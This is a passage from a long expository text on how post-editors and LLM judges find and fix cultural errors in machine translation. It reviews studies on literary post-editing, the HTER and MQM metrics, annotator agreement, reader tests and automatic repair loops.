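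The reviewers looked for creative shifts, meaning places where the translation departs acceptably from the literal wording. They also marked errors, with 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 15 for a critical one, and awarded praise for exceptionally good solutions. The researchers combined these in a score:

Creativity = 100 × [creative shifts ÷ marked passages − (error points − praise) ÷ words in the source]

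The table gives averages across the reviewers for each language.

| Version | Creative shifts, Catalan / Dutch | Error points, Catalan / Dutch | Creativity score, Catalan / Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated afresh | 82 / 79 | 31 / 75 | 43 / 41 |
| Post-edited | 65 / 63 | 66 / 221 | 33 / 25 |
| Machine translation, unedited | 15 / 26 | 416 / 528 | −8 / −7 |

Post-editing repaired most of the machine's errors, but the edited versions still had two to three times as many error points as the unaided translations and about a fifth fewer creative shifts. Post-editing also didn't save time. It took an average of 220 seconds per paragraph, compared with 216 for translating from scratch, although it required fewer than half as many keystrokes.

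A post-editor can fix an idiom but get the rest of the sentence wrong. In one sentence from the story, a man asks, "What man in my shoes wouldn't be happy?" The machine translated "in my shoes" into Catalan as "of my shoes". The post-editor correctly changed this to *al meu lloc*, "in my place", but left out the "not", so the man now asks who would be happy in his place. All three Catalan reviewers classed the phrase as a creative shift and restored the "not". After fixing an idiom, a post-editor should therefore compare the whole sentence with the source again.

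Guerberof-Arenas and Toral also cite four studies from 2019 to 2021 on literary translation into Turkish, German and Slovene, which found that machine drafts constrained translators. The evidence is consistent, but reviewers in the Vonnegut experiment rated the unedited machine versions "extremely bad", and neither Dutch translator had post-edited before. Better drafts or more practice could have produced a different result.

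### Literary translators editing language model drafts

*Extending CREAMT* (Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues, MT Summit 2025) tested this with language models. Four professional translators worked from English into Italian on about 2,200 words of Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, which is full of invented words. Each translated one part from scratch and post-edited drafts of three others. The drafts came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model that the researchers had fine-tuned on modern fiction. The researchers rotated the parts so that each method produced a complete text with work by all four translators.

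Two linguists marked the creative shifts. To calculate a text's creativity score, the researchers multiplied the share of difficult passages that had a shift by the text's COMET score, an automatic estimate of quality. The creativity scores are not comparable with those for the Vonnegut story.

| Version | Total time (minutes) | Difficult passages with a creative shift (%) | COMET | Creativity score (%) |
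|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated afresh | 116 | 30 | 0.85 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4 draft, post-edited | 64 | 32 | 0.83 | 26.5 |
| Mistral draft, post-edited | 87 | 30 | 0.83 | 24.9 |
| GPT-3.5 draft, post-edited | 120 | 24 | 0.84 | 20.1 |

The translators finished in 44 percent less time with GPT-4's drafts than when they translated from scratch, and their versions were about as creative. They took slightly longer with GPT-3.5's drafts than with no draft. The article's text describes translating from scratch as the slowest method, but this conflicts with its table of times. Castaldo and colleagues suggest that fluent drafts from language models constrain translators less than the older systems did.

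The results for GPT-4 support that suggestion, but four translators and one short excerpt are not enough to establish it. The number of edits to GPT-4's drafts ranged from 30 to 67 per 100 words depending on the translator, so a different group might have produced different scores.

The quality comparison is even weaker, because no human reviewer counted the errors and COMET does not reliably detect cultural errors or good jokes. The article also gives a second, lower COMET score for the unaided translation (80.5 out of 100) without explaining the difference. In the Vonnegut experiment, edited drafts contained far more serious errors than fresh translations, and the Italian study cannot show whether language models have removed that disadvantage.

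Castaldo and colleagues observe that bad machine translations sometimes forced post-editors to be creative. For example, Atwood calls the cities where ordinary people live "the pleeblands". The Mistral model translated this as *le plebe*, which is ungrammatical and loses the invented word, so the post-editor had to make up a phrase and wrote *terre di plebelandia*. Post-editors don't have to invent anything when a draft is literal but fluent, which may be why they leave merely acceptable translations of idioms and cultural references in place.

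In *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026), the researchers returned to the same Italian texts. They used a dictionary of emotional words to find the most intense sentences in the unaided translation, then checked whether those sentences were about as intense in the other versions. Post-editing raised the number of matching sentences from 5 to 8 for GPT-3.5 and from 6 to 7 for GPT-4, but lowered it from 6 to 4 for Mistral. The study gives the total as 20 sentences, though its percentages fit a total of 13.

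The researchers suggest that GPT-4's fluency led translators to make many small improvements, while GPT-3.5's drafts led them to rewrite the important sentences more thoroughly. This is plausible, but a difference of one or two sentences could easily be chance. The study also used the unaided translation as the standard and had no readers judge the texts, so if a post-editor found an equally good but calmer wording, it would not count as a match.

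Other work from 2026 adds little on this point. *The impact of postediting on AI generative translation in Yemeni context* (2026), a study of literary prose translated by ChatGPT between Arabic and English, concludes that translators remain essential for evaluating and refining the output, but notes that its findings may not apply to other systems or languages. It is not yet known whether drafts from late-2026 models limit literary translators.

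Post-editors can also fail to correct a translation because they barely change the draft. In *Post-Editing Vs Neural Machine Translation*, Liu, Guo and Ghosh (2025) paid a commercial service to post-edit four everyday conversations in English and Mandarin. The first delivery was identical to the machine translation. After the researchers asked for a second round, 13 bilingual participants compared the edited versions with Google Translate's.

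All 13 participants preferred the edited version of a chat between two friends. Google had translated "not much, bro" as a Chinese phrase about the number of brothers, and the post-editor changed it to the equivalent of "nothing special". But for a phone call between a son and his parents, only seven preferred the edited version, against six for the machine's. One participant objected that people don't say "you guys take care of yourselves" to their parents, and preferred the machine's more formal wording. The post-editor had made the English more casual and, for at least this reader, introduced a register error.

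### Editing too much

Over-editing often begins when a post-editor replaces an acceptable phrase with one they like better, as the specialists in Minder and colleagues' study often did. This takes time and can introduce a new error. Over-editing is harder to avoid when correcting cultural errors, because a post-editor's sense that a phrase sounds wrong may be either a personal preference or the only evidence that other readers will find the text odd.

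Professional translators often disagree about what counts as an error. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral measured agreement among their reviewers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the unedited machine versions, agreement was 0.34 in Catalan and 0.50 in Dutch. For the unaided translations, which had the fewest errors, it was 0.14 and 0.24. Such scores tend to fall when errors are rare, but the figures also suggest that a second editor who keeps correcting a good translation will increasingly change it to suit their own taste.

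*Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) reports that human post-editors changed 52.2 percent of segments, while the language models in the study changed 87 percent or more. People were more likely to revise a segment if the draft was very literal, but the correlation was only 0.03, so literalness explains almost none of their decisions. They also made some passages more literal, especially in literary texts, which can be the right repair when a draft has strayed too far from the original.

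Adaptation can change the author's meaning as well as the flavor of the text. Dickins discusses a passage in which an Arabic writer ironically calls two young lovers Qays and Layla, after a famous pair of doomed lovers. "Romeo and Juliet" gives English readers the same idea at once. But if the speaker is a villager who has never left Yemen, the adaptation makes the villager refer to Shakespeare. "Like Qays and Layla, the doomed lovers" is clumsier but keeps a reference that the villager would plausibly make.

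An edit can change who a sentence is about. In the Italian study, GPT-4 translated "She's got her own ideas" with the wrong verb form. The translator who worked from scratch wrote *Ha le sue idee* ("She has her ideas"), while the post-editor wrote *Abbiamo opinioni diverse sulla cosa* ("We have different opinions about it"). The post-edited version may suit the scene, but it adds another person and makes the disagreement explicit, when correcting the verb would have been enough.

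Post-editors can guard against unnecessary changes by writing a short reason for every cultural change, naming the reader and the likely misunderstanding. "Customers in Brazil will think of 1 May" is a good reason to change *Dia do Trabalho*, but "Sounds better" is not enough unless the client has asked for more polished prose. Edits should also preserve the author's intention, so a reference that is meant to seem strange should still seem strange afterward.

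### When to translate afresh

Post-editing works best when the cultural problems are isolated and the surrounding sentences are sound. If a travel guide has one unexplained dish and one wrong film title, a post-editor can fix both and keep the rest. Retranslating from scratch is better when the rest of the passage depends on the faulty reference, as in a slogan, a pun or an email about the wrong season. Fixing such a text phrase by phrase tends to leave traces of the old idea. For example, a September email for Brazilian readers may no longer mention Labor Day but still have "late summer" in the subject line.

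Another reason is that post-editing may not save time. The GPT-3.5 drafts in the Italian study saved no time, and neither did the drafts of the Vonnegut story. A company can test this cheaply by having its translators post-edit one page and translate a similar page from scratch, then comparing the times and the remaining errors. Counting keystrokes would be misleading, since the Vonnegut translators typed much less when post-editing but took just as long.

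Asking a model for a freer draft does not replace translating afresh. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of prompts for literary translation with ChatGPT. A minimal instruction to translate creatively worked best, but even that did not bring the output close to human translation in most of the languages. Newer models do better with explanations of the difficult lines, as they did on the Soviet comedies.

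Many texts need a mixture of new writing and post-editing. In an email, for example, a translator can write the subject line, opening and jokes from scratch and post-edit the delivery details and returns policy, if the contract allows it.

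## Measuring whether post-editing removed the errors

A common way to measure post-editing is to count the changes, but a post-editor can change much of a draft and still leave its worst error in place. To find out which errors remain, someone has to mark them in the edited text or show the text to the people it is for.

### Counting edits with HTER

Human-targeted Translation Edit Rate, or HTER, compares the machine's draft with the corrected text:

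HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) ÷ words in the corrected text

An insertion, deletion or substitution affects one word. A shift moves a run of consecutive words to another place and counts as one edit, regardless of how long the run is or how far it moves. Software searches for the smallest number of edits that turns the draft into the corrected text.

Snover, Dorr and colleagues devised HTER in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (2006) because comparing a draft with an independent human translation penalised harmless differences. In one example, the draft had "the Saudis" where the human translation had "Saudi Arabia", which counted as two errors. They therefore had people correct the draft itself and coached them to make as few edits as possible. This cut the average rate from 49.6 to 33.5 edits per 100 words. They divided the number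 of edits by the average length of the independent translations so that nobody could lower the score by writing a longer text, a safeguard the formula above lacks.

HTER's main weakness is that it counts every edit the same. Suppose an American insurer writes to a widow in Mexico about her late husband's policy, and the machine translates "Dear Carmen" as *Querida Carmen*. The Spanish is grammatical, but *querida* is how a friend or relative would usually begin. The post-editor changes the greeting to *Estimada señora*. In a 200-word letter, those two substitutions give an HTER of 2 ÷ 200 = 0.01. Replacing *también* ("also") with *además* ("besides") in two places would give the same score. A wrong greeting that the post-editor overlooks adds nothing to HTER, just like a correct one.

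Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026), in *LocQE*, faced a similar problem when they used post-edits to train quality estimation software. They scored each draft by how closely its characters matched the corrected text, then used rules to lower the score where a major error had led to only a small change. Such rules are easier to write for a wrong number than for an overly familiar greeting.

HTER also depends on who does the editing. In Minder and colleagues' study, the translators left more errors uncorrected than the language technology specialists did, and their HTER was more than 10 points lower (out of 100). A low HTER can therefore mean that the draft was good or that the post-editor missed its errors.

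HTER measures what researchers call technical effort. *Time Is Effort* (2025) distinguishes it from temporal effort, the time taken, and cognitive effort, which researchers estimate from pauses in typing, eye movements or what people say when they think aloud. A post-editor might spend ten minutes finding out how Mexican insurers address a widow and then change two words. All three types of effort describe the editor's work rather than the resulting translation.

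### Scoring the remaining errors with MQM

Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, is a scheme in which trained annotators mark each error in a translation with a type and a severity. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe the current version. By default, a minor error costs 1 point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25. Annotators can also mark a change as neutral, which costs nothing. The client can give each type of error a weight, for instance to make unsuitability for the audience count for more in marketing. The score then follows from two formulas:

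Penalty points = the sum, over all errors, of severity points × type weight

Score = 100 − penalty points per 1,000 words × (100 − pass mark) ÷ points allowed per 1,000 words

Suppose the insurer's letter has 200 words in both languages. The annotator marks the greeting as a major error and two awkward phrases as minor errors, and all error types have a weight of 1. That makes 7 points, or 35 per 1,000 words. If the client allows 10 points per 1,000 words and sets the pass mark at 90, the draft scores 100 − 35 × 10 ÷ 10 = 65. An older version of the score, which subtracts the points per 100 words from 100, would give this draft 96.5, and few clients would recognise that as a failure.

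The next table shows the letter before and after editing, assuming it takes six edits to reword the two awkward phrases. The last column shows what happens if the annotator considers the greeting a minor error.

| Version of the letter | HTER | MQM score if the greeting is a major error | MQM score if it is a minor error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | 0 | 65 | 85 |
| Only the greeting corrected | 0.01 | 90 | 90 |
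| Only the awkward phrases reworded | 0.03 | 75 | 95 |
| Everything corrected | 0.04 | 100 | 100 |

A post-editor who rewords only the awkward phrases in a letter makes three times as many edits as one who corrects only its wrong greeting. The reworded letter still fails if the wrong greeting counts as a major error. If the greeting counts as a minor error, the reworded letter passes and scores higher than the letter with the corrected greeting.

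The definition of severity is therefore crucial for cultural errors. Lommel and colleagues call an error major if it seriously affects how understandable, reliable or usable the text is, or if it appears in a highly visible place. The greeting would qualify. Researchers often define severity by meaning instead. *SiniticMTError* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2025), which annotates translations into Mandarin, Cantonese and related languages, counts an error as major only if it significantly changes the meaning of the sentence. For example, it gives a minor rating to a translation that describes the weather as *piaoliang*, a Mandarin word for "beautiful" that usually applies to people and objects. *Querida Carmen* would be minor too, because it changes the tone of the letter but not the information in it. A client who cares about tone should define severity by the error's effect on the reader.

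MQM includes categories for cultural errors. A 2018 draft list of error types, on the page of W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group*, includes "culture-specific reference", for references the intended audience will not understand. Examples are a manual that calls the steps of a process "first base" and "second base", which confuses German readers, and a security question about the street where the user grew up, in a country where streets have no names. The current scheme has a broader category, audience appropriateness. *What is MQM*, a help page from the translation software company Smartling, defines it as content that is invalid or inappropriate for the target locale or audience. LILT, another translation software company, lists culture-specific references and offensive content under it.

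Most of the cultural errors in earlier sections would nevertheless fall under other headings. With LILT's list, an annotator would probably classify them like this:

| Error | Likely MQM type |
|---|---|
| Standing-room tickets become just "tickets" | Accuracy: omission |
| "Hopeless beyond remedy" becomes "raised without medicine" | Accuracy: mistranslation |
| An insurer writes *Querida Carmen* to a widow | Style: language register |
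| Cao Cao arrives where English speakers say "speak of the devil" | Style: unidiomatic |
| A notice in Mexico compares pollution to *patitos de hule* | Audience appropriateness: culture-specific reference |

Counting only audience-appropriateness errors would miss four of these five. A client who wants to know how many cultural errors remain should ask annotators to give those errors their own tag, whatever their type.

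MQM also requires annotators to decide what counts as one error. The swimwear email for Brazil has a single cultural problem, the wrong season, but it affects nearly every sentence, so one annotator might record one error and another ten. Adding up points can also misrepresent long texts. Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer of translations who would fail a one-page sample for one major mistranslation and a seven-page sample for three or four. A score that divides by length would fail the seven-page sample only at seven.

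### Error Span Annotation

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler method. Annotators mark each faulty stretch of a translation as minor or major, without choosing an error type, and use a special tag for missing content. They then score the segment from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view. No formula links the marks to the score, so an annotator who thinks the greeting ruins the letter can take off 40 points for it.

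The researchers tested the method on English–German translations by 12 machine translation systems and one human. Annotators typically took 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM. They also didn't need training in MQM, whose specialists earned twice as much. Both methods ranked 94.9 percent of the possible pairs among the 13 sets of translations in the same order as an earlier MQM evaluation by experts.

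Error Span Annotation suits cultural errors in one respect, because annotators can mark a phrase that seems wrong without categorizing the error. But the client then cannot tell whether a low score comes from cultural errors or from clumsy grammar. Someone can classify the marked phrases afterwards, though this uses up some of the time saved.

Annotators can miss errors just as post-editors do. To check whether annotators were paying attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". The annotators marked the nonsense only 56 percent of the time with Error Span Annotation and 76 percent with MQM, so if they mark no errors, that is only weak evidence that the text has none.

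### How much annotators agree

Scores depend heavily on who marks the errors. Kocmi and colleagues' MQM annotators marked an average of 0.53 errors per segment, while the experts in the earlier evaluation marked 3.37 in the same segments. If one team scored a draft and another scored the edited version, the client could see a large improvement or decline that came entirely from the change of team. The same people should score both versions, without knowing which is which.

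Researchers often measure agreement on where the errors are with a statistic called F1. Suppose one annotator marks four errors, another marks six, and three of their marks overlap. Precision is the share of the second annotator's marks that match the first's, 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50. Recall is the share of the first annotator's marks that the second also found, 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.60

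An F1 of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means that no marks overlap.

In October 2026, three researchers at Apple used F1 to compare separate rounds of human annotation with each other and with four language models. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, report these results:

| Translations | Method | F1 between human rounds | F1 between humans and each model |
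|---|---|---|---|
| English–German and Chinese–English | MQM | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Web pages in 70 language pairs | MQM | 0.36 | 0.23–0.33 |
| Several kinds of text in 14 language pairs | Error Span Annotation | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |

Even these figures come from a lenient measure, because two marks count as overlapping if they share a single character, even when their type and severity differ. When the type also had to match, the human rounds reached 0.37 for mistranslations and 0.00 for register in the first set, and 0.29 and 0.05 in the web pages. Register errors were fairly rare, and two annotators who mark the same pronoun but label it "register" and "awkward" count as disagreeing, so these lower figures probably understate how often people notice the same problem. The guidelines for the web pages have no type for culture-specific references, so the study doesn't show how well annotators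 agree on them.

The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, none of which was among the strongest available in October 2026. The researchers turned reasoning off or kept it low for the last three. In 25 of the 70 language pairs, Gemini's scores agreed with human scores significantly better than the human scores agreed with each other, and in seven pairs they agreed significantly less well. Twenty of the 25 were pairs without English, where the human scores agreed particularly poorly, so the result is better evidence of inconsistent human annotation than of Gemini's accuracy.

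Human annotators agreed very well about one kind of regional error. About 60 percent of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. Annotators had instructions to score any translation in the wrong variety 0, and agreement between their scores for Egyptian Arabic exceeded 0.90 out of 1 in every kind of text. The models had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores for their accuracy.

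### Careless annotators or different readers

When annotators disagree about a cultural error, one of them may have made a mistake, or the translation may suit some readers and not others.

The best evidence that annotators make mistakes is that they disagree with themselves. When Kocmi and colleagues asked MQM annotators to repeat their work two months later, only 29 percent of the errors overlapped with errors the same person had marked before. A person's sense of politeness rarely changes that much in two months. Almaghout and colleagues found that human rounds in Hindi and Thai agreed with each other at about chance level or below, while Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other, which suggests that one of the rounds was faulty. Practice can reduce disagreement. The Mandarin annotators for *SiniticMTError* became clearly more consistent after they had marked 50 sentences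 and discussed them with a language lead, though some of them may just have learned to apply the lead's opinion.

Lommel and colleagues argue that the differences are real, and call low agreement on short samples "a feature" because interpretation depends on a reader's culture, education and experience. Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014), in *MQM*, had complained that reviews of translations were often "subjective statements of taste". With cultural errors, though, the client may need to know about taste. If a bank in Madrid uses the familiar *tú*, one customer may find it friendly and another disrespectful. Neither is mistaken, and an average of their scores wouldn't describe either reaction. Van Doren and colleagues' results fit this account, since raters given the same emails and instructions agreed much more about holidays than about idioms.

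Lommel and colleagues also report that trained linguists agree more on longer samples, which fits the first explanation better than their own. Random slips tend to cancel out over a long text, but a customer's dislike of *tú* would persist throughout it.

Both explanations are probably true, and a client can separate them by asking the same people twice. If individuals change their answers, the disagreement is mostly noise, and more annotators or better training will help. If each person gives the same answer again, the disagreement reflects real differences between readers. The client then needs to know how many object and who they are, because a third of customers taking offence is a serious problem even if the average score is good. The client can also settle the question in advance through instructions, as with Egyptian Arabic.

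### Tests on intended readers

Tests on ordinary readers can show whether an error has any effect, because these readers want to follow a story or find out what an insurer needs from them, whereas annotators look for errors. In a comprehension test, readers explain what the text means or what they are being asked to do. In a test for offence, they describe their impression of the sender. In a response test, researchers record what people do, such as whether they return a form, and can compare two versions by sending each to a random half of the customers.

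Readers' ratings do not always match the error counts. For *To be or not to be*, Guerberof-Arenas and Toral gave the Vonnegut translations from their earlier experiment to 223 readers. Catalan readers rated the fresh translation higher than the post-edited one for engagement, enjoyment and their reception of it as a translation. Dutch readers rated the post-edited version higher, although it had about three times as many error points. The differences between these two versions were not statistically significant, but readers rated the unedited machine translation significantly lower. Readers without the source may not notice some errors, since a sentence that has lost its "not" can still make sense.

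Gerrits and Guerberof Arenas (2025), in *To MT or not to MT*, used the same Dutch texts and tracked the eye movements of eight people, two for each of the three translations and two for the English original. They then tested and interviewed the readers. The two who read the unedited machine translation did best on the multiple-choice comprehension questions, but said in the interviews that they struggled to follow the story and did not enjoy it. The fresh translation scored higher than the post-edited one for engagement and enjoyment, but lower for reception.

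With two readers per version, these averages mean little, but the interviews show that a plot quiz can miss confusion. Eye movements are also hard to interpret. Readers spent more effort on passages that required creative translation, especially in the fresh translation, and the researchers suspect this reflected enjoyment. They found no effect of errors on reading effort.

*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, June 2026) tested newer models but no human post-editing. Fifteen keen readers compared published English translations of 15 novels with versions that AI agents had drafted and revised. After reading whole excerpts of about 8,000 words, readers preferred the human version in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. When they compared passages of about 300 words side by side, they preferred it in 522 of 772, a significant difference. Side-by-side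 reading seems to make people notice more than they would when reading a single book. Readers identified the AI version in only 17 of 30 cases and tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human, so a fair test should not tell them which version is human.

None of these three studies tested readers on language model drafts that a human had post-edited, and none measured offence or what readers did afterwards. An insurer that wants to know how its edited letter comes across would have to run its own test with enough readers. If 5 percent of customers would take offence, a random group of five has a 77 percent chance of including none of them (0.95⁵). With 60 readers, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

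## How well language models do the reviewing themselves

Post-editing combines two jobs, finding errors and correcting them, and a language model can attempt either. Researchers call a model that finds or grades errors an LLM judge. In automatic post-editing, a second model corrects the translation, or the first model revises its own. The two jobs need separate tests because a model can do one well and the other badly. It might recognise that *Querida Carmen* is too intimate for an insurer and then suggest a greeting too cold for a widow. Or it might fix the greeting by chance while rewriting the whole letter.

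### Thin and thick errors

*JuICE* (2026), a study by researchers at the Korean university KAIST, Google and Indonesia's Universitas Gadjah Mada, measures how well LLM judges find cultural errors in original text rather than translations. Three language models wrote 1,050 answers to everyday requests for stories, creative ideas and practical advice. The target countries were the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, and the answers are in English, Korean, Indonesian or Bengali. Another model then removed grammatical errors so that they would not dominate the results.

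The researchers recruited 44 native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the country concerned. Two of them independently read each answer and marked anything that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did the same. The annotators then checked each other's marks and those of the models. An error stayed in the collection only if every person who checked it agreed, which left 7,470 marked passages.

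The annotators found an average of 2.26 errors per answer, while the final collection has about seven. A large part of the collection therefore consists of errors that only the models found and both annotators later accepted. This suggests that a model can be useful for a second check, although people may also accept a plausible explanation of an error that would never have bothered them.

*JuICE* divides the errors into thin and thick, adapting the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's idea of "thick description". A thin error breaks a rule or contradicts a fact that anyone can look up, such as a misspelling or the wrong date for a holiday. Recognizing a thick error takes interpretation by someone who knows the place. One answer set in Indonesia used the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Another put a character from Bangladesh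 in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Neither passage contains a false statement. *Querida Carmen* would also be a thick error because the fault is in the tone.

Thick errors made up 46.5 percent of the errors human annotators found, compared with 39.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.0 percent for GPT-5.1. The human share was 69.7 percent for American answers in English but only 36.1 percent for Bangladeshi answers in Bengali, where many obvious language errors had survived the clean-up. The researchers suggest that these drew attention away from subtler errors. If so, human reviewers should notice more cultural errors as drafts become more fluent, though the two groups of annotators may also have differed in other ways.

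### What the judges missed

Ten models then searched the answers for errors. A model's mark counted as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with an error in the collection. The best F1, the combined measure of precision and recall, was 0.51. These are the five highest scorers:

| Judge | Marks that matched a known error (%) | Known errors found (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 | 55 | 0.51 |
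| GPT-5.5 | 48 | 52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39 | 58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55 | 36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59 | 34 | 0.43 |

The collection probably inflates the scores of some of these judges, since earlier Gemini and GPT models helped build it. No judge found more than 48 percent of the errors that human annotators had found. The best F1 on those errors was only 0.26, but this understates the judges' performance, because a judge would have lost precision for marking a genuine error that only the models had noticed.

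The false alarms in the table are also hard to interpret. Every checker had to agree before an error entered the collection, so a model is counted wrong for marking an error that one Korean annotator accepted and another rejected. Disagreement over the boundaries of an error is a smaller problem, because the best F1 rose to just 0.57 when the judges only had to say whether a sentence contained an error. In that test, Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 77 percent of the sentences it flagged but found only 24 percent of the faulty ones.

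Among the six best judges, recall depended on the type of error:

| Type of error | Thin or thick | Errors found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language mistakes | Thin | 36–72 |
| False statements about a culture | Thin | 38–69 |
| Wrong associations, such as jasmine | Thick | 25–55 |
| Cultural concepts drawn too broadly or narrowly | Thick | 28–47 |
| Missing context that readers need | Thick | 19–31 |

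Missing context may be the hardest problem for a judge to catch, because no phrase is faulty and the judge has to know what a local writer would have included. The same problem arises when a translation keeps a reference that the original readers understood but the new ones do not, such as the ducks in the pollution notice.

Looking up facts does not make the reviewing reliable. The researchers tried an older method that breaks an answer into claims and checks each one. Its F1 against the human annotations was 0.20 with Wikipedia as evidence and 0.12 with Google Search. In another test, an answer about Korean desserts said that modern bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. Korean annotators found this unnatural, but a model judged the answer consistent with a documented custom, the sweetness of Korean garlic bread.

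The researchers also gave a judge, Gemma 4 31B, definitions and examples of each error type. It then found 38.5 percent of the errors, up from 34.0 percent, but the share of its marks that were correct fell from 59.8 to 52.1 percent. F1 barely changed, from 0.43 to 0.44. Recall rose more for thick errors (6.8 percentage points) than for thin ones (4.5). Giving it examples of only thin errors made it worse at finding four of the five thick types. A client who writes instructions for an LLM judge should therefore include examples of wrong tone and wrong associations, and expect more false alarms.

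Most of the annotators came from university communities, so the collection may overrepresent what young, educated people notice. A model also sorted the errors into types. Its agreement with human sorting was only moderate, about the same as the agreement between people.

### From original answers to translations

A model that judges translations has the source text, which should help it find omissions and mistranslations. The source may help less with thick errors, and could even hide them. A model that has just processed "rubber duckies", like a human reviser who reads the English first, has already been given the meaning that *patitos de hule* is supposed to suggest. *JuICE* cannot show which effect is stronger.

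In a small test on real translations, Zamaraeva and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to list the problems in GPT-5.2's subtitles for the Soviet comedies. Only a small share of its complaints concerned the famous lines. A smaller model then compared those complaints with the expert explanations of why each line was difficult. It rated most of the complaints as unnecessarily harsh and few as relevant to the real difficulty. Because a model graded the judge, this is weaker evidence than a human check, but it fits the pattern in *JuICE*. A judge that sees the whole text can focus mostly on things that matter little to the audience.

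The judges in both tests were older models than GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which found most of the famous lines when the researchers had them search the web. Part of GPT-5.4's trouble may therefore have come from the general request to find problems. It might have done better if asked first to list every joke, allusion and form of address, and only then to judge each one.

LLM judges become more reliable when they have something to compare the translation with. Explanations of the Chinese phrases helped the judge that Han and colleagues used. Yuan and colleagues found that a published human translation substantially improved their judge's assessments of culture-specific items in novels, but a company that already had a good human translation would not need a machine translation.

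### A loop of diagnosis and repair

In *Diagnose, Then Repair*, Wang and Wu (2026) describe a system they built at Amazon that corrects translations of online shopping texts using a judge's list of errors. First, software searches an archive of good translations for sentences similar to the one under review. A judge then reads the source, the draft and those examples, and lists each error with its location, type, severity and, where possible, a suggested correction. If the judge finds no errors, the process stops. Otherwise, a separate model corrects the listed errors and records which entry prompted each change.

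The instructions to both models contain what Wang and Wu call an edit contract, which requires the judge to say what should change and the repair model to leave everything else alone. For the insurer's letter, the judge might list *Querida Carmen* as a major register error and point to an archived letter that begins *Estimada señora*. The repair model would then change the greeting without rephrasing the paragraph about the policy. The contract is meant to prevent over-editing, which human post-editors also do.

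The researchers tested the system on translations from English into six languages, with about 5,000 segments per language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the drafts, Claude Opus 4.5 judged them, and seven models tried the repairs. The table gives COMET scores out of 100 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 making the repairs, except in the last row, where Claude Opus 4.5 judged and repaired the drafts in a single pass.

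| What the judge had to work with | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No judge and no repair | 86.4 | 87.8 |
| Standard instructions for marking errors | 86.5 | 88.0 |
| Detailed definitions and the edit contract as well | 86.6 | 88.9 |
| Examples from the archive as well | 89.9 | 90.8 |
| All of the above, with one model doing both jobs | 89.4 | 88.7 |

Almost all of the German gain and most of the Chinese gain came from the archive. Without its examples of how the company's translators had handled similar sentences, the judge and the repair model together hardly improved the drafts.

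Wang and Wu attribute part of the success to separating diagnosis from repair, but their evidence for this is mixed. They call French an anomaly because the single-pass version scored slightly higher there, but in their full results it scored higher in three of the six languages: French, Italian and Japanese. The single-pass version also used a stronger model to make the corrections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using one stage or two.

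A second round of repairs mostly made the translations worse. When the seven models reviewed the corrected German translations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 31.8 percent as still containing errors, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and the larger of two open OpenAI models each flagged only 5.1 percent. Further changes by the models lowered the COMET score for five of them, left it unchanged for one and raised it by 0.14 for the other. Asking a model to keep checking until it finds no more errors is therefore a poor way to improve a translation.

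These results are weak evidence about cultural errors. The abstract reports strong agreement with human annotators, but the results section contains only automatic scores, and COMET often fails to detect idioms translated literally and unneeded explanations. It also gives higher scores to translations that resemble a human reference, and here the references came from the same company archive as the examples. CometKiwi, which uses no reference, scored the repaired Italian and Japanese translations lower than the unrepaired drafts. The system may have learned Amazon's house style without improving those translations in other respects, though house style includes some cultural choices, such as how to address a customer.

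### Learning from approved translations

*AI Post-Editing in Production* (Nunziatini and Speroni, 2026) reports a test by the translation company Welocalize of its own product, a similar system. The product gives a language model the draft, similar translations that people have already reviewed, and style rules for the language. The study covered 71,262 segments in ten languages. Sixty professional translators ranked the versions of a sample of 6,618 segments, with ties allowed, and marked the errors. They did not know which system had produced each version.

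| System | Ranked first (%) | Share of all errors (%) | Share of major and critical errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, then automatic post-editing | 57 | 15.8 | 13.7 |
| The company's usual mix of drafts, then automatic post-editing | 47 | 19.1 | 21.7 |
| Google Translate alone | 44 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Direct translation by the same language model | 41 | 21.1 | 19.7 |
| DeepL alone | 38 | 23.6 | 25.0 |

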